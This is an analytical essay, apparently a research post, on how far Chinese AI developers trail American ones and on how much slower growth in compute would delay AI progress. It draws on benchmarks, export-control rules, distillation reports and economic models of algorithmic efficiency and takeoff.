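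These statements mostly concern customers. DeepSeek's technical reports give more detail about the effect on the models themselves. In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the company wrote that its model had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because of "fewer total training FLOPs". It claimed to have roughly matched GPT-5 on reasoning, and planned to close the knowledge gap with more pre-training.

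V4 followed that plan. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives V4-Pro 49 billion active parameters (those the model uses for each token) and 33 trillion training tokens. By the formula of six FLOP per active parameter per token, pre-training took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about half the usual estimate for GPT-4. DeepSeek reports that the gap in knowledge shrank considerably, although V4-Pro still trailed Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. DeepSeek also changed the model's design and optimizer, so the extra compute may not explain all of the improvement.

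Comparing V4-Pro with V4-Flash removes most of those differences. The two models share a design and trained on almost the same amount of text, but Flash has only 13 billion active parameters, so its pre-training took about a quarter as much compute. Flash did worse on tests of knowledge and on the hardest agent tasks. It came close to Pro on reasoning when DeepSeek let it think for longer, which shifts some of the compute from training to inference. A shortage of training compute therefore seems to hurt some abilities much more than others. The comparison can't show the effect of a shortage of experimental compute, because both models benefited from the same experiments.

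### How far behind are the Chinese developers?

Most measurements compare open models, whose weights anyone can download, with closed ones. Chinese developers make the best open models, so this is a fair substitute for comparing the two countries. The usual method is to find the oldest closed model that performs as well as a new open one and count the months between their releases.

Epoch AI found that from January 2026, open models trailed closed ones by an average of four months on the ECI, its combined benchmark score, slightly more than the three months in an earlier analysis of its own. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking skills. The best open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, matched closed models from four months earlier on 70 short tasks, and one from nearly seven months earlier on longer attacks against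 simulated company networks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives two later results, one for hacking and one for reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly.

| Test | Gap |
|---|---|
| ECI, from January 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| Reasoning, V4-Pro (*DeepSeek-V4*) | 3–6 months |
| Short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 (AISI) | 4 months |
| Simulated network attacks, GLM-5.2 (AISI) | just under 7 months |
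| Hacking index, October 2026 (Epoch AI) | 6–7 months |
| Furniture assembly, September 2026 (Epoch AI) | about 7 months |

It's unclear whether the gap is growing. For most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months in hacking, so by that measure the open models had been catching up. But AISI warns that its results don't apply to other skills and don't predict whether open models will match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. In a later joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder. Tom's Hardware projects that the overall gap could reach nine months. Artificial Analysis had also recently changed its index, and some of the new tests put Chinese models further behind.

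A gap of a few months can correspond to a large difference in compute because the frontier moves quickly. The average gap was 8 ECI points. Based on Epoch AI's relation between compute and ECI, closing that gap with the same algorithms would take 3.4 times as much training compute (e^(8/6.5)).

Even so, the gap is much smaller than the difference in resources would suggest. OpenAI's R&D compute budget in 2024 was more than 20 times Z.ai's over roughly the following year. OpenAI's fleet quadruples every year, so a company with a twentieth of its compute has about as much as OpenAI had a little over two years before. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind on AISI's tests, rather than the two years or so we would expect if models depended only on their developer's own compute. Z.ai's budget has probably grown since it listed on the stock exchange, but that alone is unlikely to explain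 the difference.

### What followers save

One explanation is that a follower needs far fewer experiments. Suppose a leader uses 100,000 chip-hours to test 50 ideas, at 2,000 each, and finds five that work. A follower that knows which five to test needs only 10,000. It can learn this from published work, and Denain and Wu point out that it can also learn from rumours or by studying how the leader's model behaves. Even knowing that something is possible helps researchers decide where to concentrate.

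A company that copied every advance six months late would improve as fast as the leader. Its rate of progress wouldn't be evidence of how much compute matters, because that rate would depend on the leader's experiments. If the leader lost half its chips and slowed down, the follower would slow down too. The small gap between them shows that imitation takes relatively little compute, but not that the leader could have made its discoveries with less.

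Distilling a leader's model saves even more. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude linked to suspected distillation by developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times. Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance, which it attributes to its own changes to the model's design. Both companies have a commercial interest in their claims.

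An unnamed source in the Reuters report said that American companies' new safeguards against distillation had helped delay Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5. Another unnamed source said the safeguards had slowed Moonshot, which had begun to distil from Google's and Meta's models instead. If these accounts are right, the gap between Chinese and American models is small partly because Chinese developers benefited indirectly from the compute that went into American models.

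DeepSeek is the strongest example of a Chinese company that does more than follow. Its researchers devised multi-head latent attention, and its V4-Pro model needs a tenth of the key-value cache that V3.2 needed with a million tokens of context. Sanderson and colleagues note that its earlier V3 model took 2.8 million chip-hours to train, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million on better chips and performed no better. That elevenfold difference is good evidence that algorithms can replace compute in a final training run. The comparison leaves out the experiments that produced the algorithms, and some people doubt DeepSeek's figure.

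### Other reasons to be behind

It would also be hasty to blame the whole lag on export controls. Meta was behind for much of the same period, even though it had about a million H100-equivalents and faced no controls. Chinese developers also had less money than OpenAI. DeepSeek's chief executive denied that a lack of money was holding his own company back, saying that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem" (quoted by Sanderson and colleagues). But DeepSeek may be unusual, and the remark dates from 2024.

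Talent and leadership also differ between companies. When Lin resigned from Alibaba in March 2026, a Chinese news article translated by Willison included the view that his leadership was one of the main reasons for Qwen's results, "given far fewer resources than competitors". A company with the same chips but a weaker leader might have been much further behind.

The controls also reduced Chinese companies' compute by an unknown amount. Mint reports that $1 billion of banned chips entered China over a few months in 2025, and Chinese companies could legally rent Nvidia chips in other countries. There are no estimates of their fleets comparable to those for the five American developers, since Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) covers only American companies so far. Without such estimates, nobody can say how many months of delay a given loss of chips caused.

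### Better tests

A more informative comparison would relate each company's original innovations to the compute it uses for experiments. Researchers would first have to identify who discovered each improvement, so that companies got no credit for copying. They would also have to weight each improvement by how much compute it saves at large scale, or a minor adjustment would count as much as the transformer.

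The ratio of innovations to compute could still mislead. Suppose one company has ten times the experimental compute of another and makes twice as many equally valuable discoveries. The smaller company makes five times as many discoveries per chip-hour, but the larger one innovates faster. It is more useful to measure the percentage increase in discoveries associated with 1% more compute across companies, which here is about 0.3% (log 2 ÷ log 10 ≈ 0.3). The companies would also need similar staff, or the estimate would mix up the effects of chips and talent. The leading American companies currently publish neither their experimental compute nor many of their discoveries, so a count based on papers would favour open developers like DeepSeek.

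The November rule on renting overseas Nvidia chips to Chinese companies may be a better natural experiment than the original controls. Since 19 November 2026, operators have needed a licence to provide Chinese companies with more than the computing power of about 750 H100s. Existing providers have until 17 February 2027 to get one, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). The rule should hurt some developers more than others. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas Nvidia chips, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to use its processors.

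Researchers could therefore compare how much each company's lag changes. Suppose Moonshot's lag grew from five months to ten, while DeepSeek's grew from five to seven. The two months common to both might reflect the distillation crackdown or faster progress in America, and Moonshot's other three would be an estimate of the rule's effect, assuming everything else affects the two companies equally. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that he expects the distillation crackdown to slow post-training first and the loss of chips to slow the large pre-training runs behind flagship models. That difference could help separate the two effects.

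Moonshot has released a major model about every six months, and according to the Reuters report it expects the interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. A longer interval would be strong evidence that compute determines how fast Moonshot progresses, but only if the later models improved no more than usual. A company that releases half as often could progress just as fast if each model improved twice as much, so measuring its progress requires comparing the models' capabilities as well as counting releases. One source expects the next flagship, Kimi K4, around the middle of 2027.

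## How much would slower growth in compute delay AI progress?

OpenAI's computing capacity has roughly quadrupled every year since 2023, while the world's total tripled in 2025. A company's compute can grow faster than the world's only if the company takes a larger share of the total. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025, so they can keep increasing their share for some years. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the total supply.

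### When the leaders run out of room

Suppose two companies together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the world total triples. Their share rises by a third each year, so it doubles in about two and a half years and reaches 80% within five. They would probably never get the rest, because Google, Meta and many smaller firms need chips too.

The five-year estimate is very sensitive to the growth rates. OpenAI expects to have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 GW at the end of the year, its power will have grown 2.5-fold a year instead of threefold. Its compute will have grown faster, about 3.4-fold a year, because newer chips do more per watt. If two companies' compute grew 3.4-fold a year against threefold, they would need 11 years to go from 20% to 80%.

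But the world's supply may not keep tripling. IDC (2026), a market research firm, forecasts that spending on AI infrastructure will rise by about 56% in 2026 to $497 billion, then by about 30% a year to $1.08 trillion in 2029, and by 12% to $1.21 trillion in 2030. If a dollar buys 30% more computing each year, as Epoch AI says it has in the past, and nobody retires old chips, the world's stock of computing would grow about 2.4-fold in 2026 but 1.6-fold in 2030. Two companies that started with a combined 20% share and kept quadrupling their computing each year would then need every AI chip in the world by the middle of 2028.

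Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, also expects a slowdown. It forecasts that the world's AI compute, measured in power, will go from growing about 2.2-fold a year now to 1.25-fold a year by 2031, when the total reaches about 370 GW. If efficiency improves as it has in OpenAI's fleet, 1.25-fold growth in power would mean about 1.7-fold growth in computing. The main constraint in this forecast is the supply of the lithography machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. If half the capacity of these machines went to AI, they could produce enough chips between 2026 and 2031 for 390 to 430 GW, not much more than the forecast. However, the expected slowdown comes from work by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that had not yet been published.

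If the leading AI developers could no longer increase their share of the industry's compute but total supply kept tripling each year, their growth would only fall from fourfold to threefold, which would matter little. To keep quadrupling their compute, they would need the whole industry's supply to quadruple too. With chip performance per dollar improving by 30% a year, capital spending would have to roughly triple annually, from $1 trillion in 2027 to more than $9 trillion in 2029, or about 9% of the world's current output. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically accelerates economic growth. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, similarly argues that funding can't sustain the present pace beyond about 2029 without a transformative commercial success. Without one, repeating this decade's growth in pre-training compute would take until about 2050.

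Long construction times could slow growth even if funding continues. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that every tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year between planning a model and deploying it. Investors who want to see a return before they pay for the next expansion therefore have to wait longer each time. On this assumption, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2035 instead of 2030. OpenAI has shown no sign of this slowdown so far. Its spending on compute grew about 2.2-fold in the year to mid-2025, and the company planned to triple that spending in 2026.

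Final training runs may also reach a limit on their length. Their compute has grown 4.8-fold a year, partly because the runs have become longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* calculates that the compute available for a one-year run has grown only 3.2-fold a year. It projects that the largest runs will last a year by about March 2029, with a 90% interval from February 2028 to November 2030. If companies don't want to train for longer than that, the compute used in their runs will then grow at the slower rate.

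### How long would a thousandfold gain take?

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 12-fold a year, and a thousandfold gain takes ln 1,000 ÷ ln 12 ≈ 2.8 years. The table shows what happens when compute grows more slowly.

| Annual growth in compute | Years if efficiency still triples | Years if efficiency slows in proportion |
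|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 3-fold | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| 2-fold | 3.9 | 5.6 |
| 1.7-fold | 4.2 | 7.3 |

"In proportion" means that both growth rates fall by the same fraction on a logarithmic scale. Slowing compute growth from fourfold to twofold a year halves its rate, from two doublings a year to one. Efficiency growth also halves, from threefold to √3, or about 1.7-fold, a year. The slowdown in compute then delays progress by 2.8 years instead of 1.1.

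A standard economic model of research gives a reason to expect this:

growth rate of efficiency ∝ (experimental compute)^λ ÷ (efficiency)^β

Here λ measures how much more progress extra experiments bring, and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. As efficiency rises, each further improvement takes more experiments, so researchers need more compute to keep up the same pace. In the long run, efficiency grows at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute. If compute has quadrupled each year while efficiency tripled, λ/β is ln 3 ÷ ln 4, or about 0.79.

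The last column somewhat overstates the delay, because algorithmic progress wouldn't slow down immediately. When compute growth first falls, the company still has all its chips, and its next ideas are no harder to find. With λ at 1, the model gives 5.1 years for twofold growth instead of 5.6.

The formula leaves out researchers, whether human or artificial. If researchers can make up for missing experiments, efficiency may keep tripling and the middle column applies. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates give conflicting answers on whether researchers can do this, and for twofold growth the delay differs by up to 1.7 years depending on which is right.

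### Forecasts that include a slowdown

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, applied this model to the time horizon that METR measures. An AI model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the AI completes half the time. They assumed that experimental compute is the only input to algorithmic progress. Because compute and time horizons both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, their model implies that halving the growth rate of R&D compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

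One forecast bases future compute on OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, as The Information reported them in September 2025, and assumes that growth then stays at its 2029–2030 rate. Compute grows at about its historical rate until 2028 and then slows. Models would reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 if the old trend had continued. At 80% reliability, they would reach it seven years later than on the old trend. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown begins.

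To test the link between compute and horizon, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two open families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Ten times as much training compute was associated with a horizon about 2.8 times as long. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the families, or 95% after a correction for large models trained on too little text. Two families are limited evidence, and the gains seemed to level off in the largest models. When they allowed for this levelling off, the estimated delay in reaching a one-week horizon rose from two years to seven.

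The forecast's dates are outdated. They start from a trend in which horizons doubled every seven months, but recently horizons have doubled about every four months. If models reach a one-month horizon before compute growth slows, the slowdown won't delay that milestone. OpenAI's spending plans have also changed since 2025.

A more basic objection is that the model rules out any acceleration from automated research, as Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge. They also tried a version that gives labour two-thirds of the weight in research and assumes OpenAI's staff grows 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by 45% instead of 50%. But that version counts only human staff. With the same parameters, labour growing 6.7-fold a year would fully offset a fall in compute growth from fourfold to twofold. No company can hire people that fast, but it might add AI agents that fast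 for a while if it had the chips to run them. The extra labour would achieve less if the elasticity of substitution were below 1, the value this version assumes.

*How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* uses a modified version of the AI Futures Project's model to simulate a company suddenly losing 90% of its R&D compute. The loss is spread evenly over experiments, research agents and final training runs, and the company's compute then stays constant. "Takeoff" is the period in which AI takes over AI research and improves rapidly. In the simulations, it is about six times slower than for a company that keeps all its chips, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times.

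The slowdown is less than tenfold because the company keeps the models it has already trained. Progress at first falls to a tenth of its former rate, then partly recovers as better algorithms make each new hour of training more valuable. The derivation leads to

slowdown = (*k* × 10^β)^(1/(1+β))

where *k* is the factor by which research effort falls. If *k* is 4 and β is 1, the slowdown is √40, or about 6.3. If ideas barely get harder to find, β is near zero and the slowdown is simply *k*. If they get harder very quickly, it approaches 10.

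The result depends heavily on *k*. In the AI Futures Project's model, the pace of research during takeoff depends almost entirely on experimental compute, because AI labour is plentiful by then. The forecasters estimated the importance of experimental compute by polling AI researchers, so the sixfold slowdown relies on the same kind of judgement as the interviews about 30 fast copies of each employee. If the cut came two years before AI could fully automate coding, the median slowdown would be about fivefold.

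The philosopher Toby Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+". In *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord*, he says companies could still increase the compute for reinforcement learning about tenfold before it matched pre-training, and perhaps tenfold again, so he expected only a little slowing in 2026. After that, each further gain would require a very large increase in total compute. He also thinks benchmarks make recent models look better than they are, because reinforcement learning works best on tasks with answers that a program can check.

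A participant in the thread asked whether revenue from better models can cover their rising cost. If a task that takes twice as long is worth twice as much, a company can't profitably spend more than twice the compute to automate it. OpenAI argues that stronger models bring in enough extra revenue to fund the next round of compute. The participant found it implausible that value is strictly proportional to task length and asked for evidence on how value rises with capability, but Ord's replies don't provide any.

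*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI scaling series* objects that progress would stay fast even if investment stopped rising as a share of the economy. Algorithms improve about threefold a year and hardware 1.4-fold, for a combined 4.2-fold a year, or a tenfold gain every 1.6 years. This is correct if algorithmic progress doesn't depend on compute growth. If algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute growth, which would fall from fourfold to 1.4-fold a year, algorithms improve only about 1.3-fold a year and a tenfold combined gain takes 3.8 years.

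### Reasons to expect a smaller delay

The slowdown may come later than these forecasts assume. Epoch AI's *AI 2030* argues that compute, investment and energy supply will probably keep growing exponentially until 2030, although a change in investors' mood could interrupt that growth. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year for the four years from the end of 2026, it will rise about 20,000-fold before any slowdown starts. By then AI could be earning enough to pay for a much larger build-out, so slow growth in compute is most likely if AI has disappointed its customers.

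Even if spending stopped rising, the stock of chips would continue to grow. Suppose a company has just tripled its compute, so two-thirds of it is new. If the company keeps its annual spending constant, gets 30% more compute per dollar each year and retires no chips, its compute grows by 87% in the first year, 60% in the second and 49% in the third. After four years it has more than six times what it started with. Growth gradually falls towards 30% a year, and does so sooner if old chips wear out.

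Epoch AI is right that there is no reason to expect a "wall" when compute growth slows, because research would continue even on a fixed stock of compute. But it would soon become much slower if compute were the only input. In the model with λ at 1, the next tripling of efficiency would take 2.2 years instead of one, and the tripling after that would take nearly nine.

A company can also postpone a slowdown in the growth of its final training runs by giving them a larger share of its chips. In 2024, final training runs used about 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute. Raising that share to 50% would allow a run five times as large, which equals a little over a year of growth at a rate of fourfold per year. The company could make this increase only once, and it would cut the compute for the rest of R&D by 44%.

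There is some evidence that algorithms can improve a great deal without larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues note that the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, so the improvement didn't need a frontier-sized run. But researchers made these gains while the field's total compute was growing enormously, and some of the methods may have come from much larger experiments. Gundlach and colleagues also attribute most of the earlier gains they reconstructed to changes that help mainly in larger runs.

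Automated research could shorten the delay most. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* models what happens once AI can do all the work of AI research and improves its own software. It gives about a 60% chance that three or more years of progress would happen in one year, and about a 20% chance of ten or more. Either speedup would more than make up for the 1.1-year delay in the middle column of the table. The estimates depend on a guess that efficiency can rise by another 6 to 16 factors of ten before it reaches a limit, and on the forecasters' chosen ranges for the other inputs.

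By Cunningham and colleagues' rough calibration, AI still seems to speed up AI research too little for the acceleration to sustain itself. If this effect becomes strong enough while the leading developers can still expand their compute, slower compute growth could delay AI progress only slightly.
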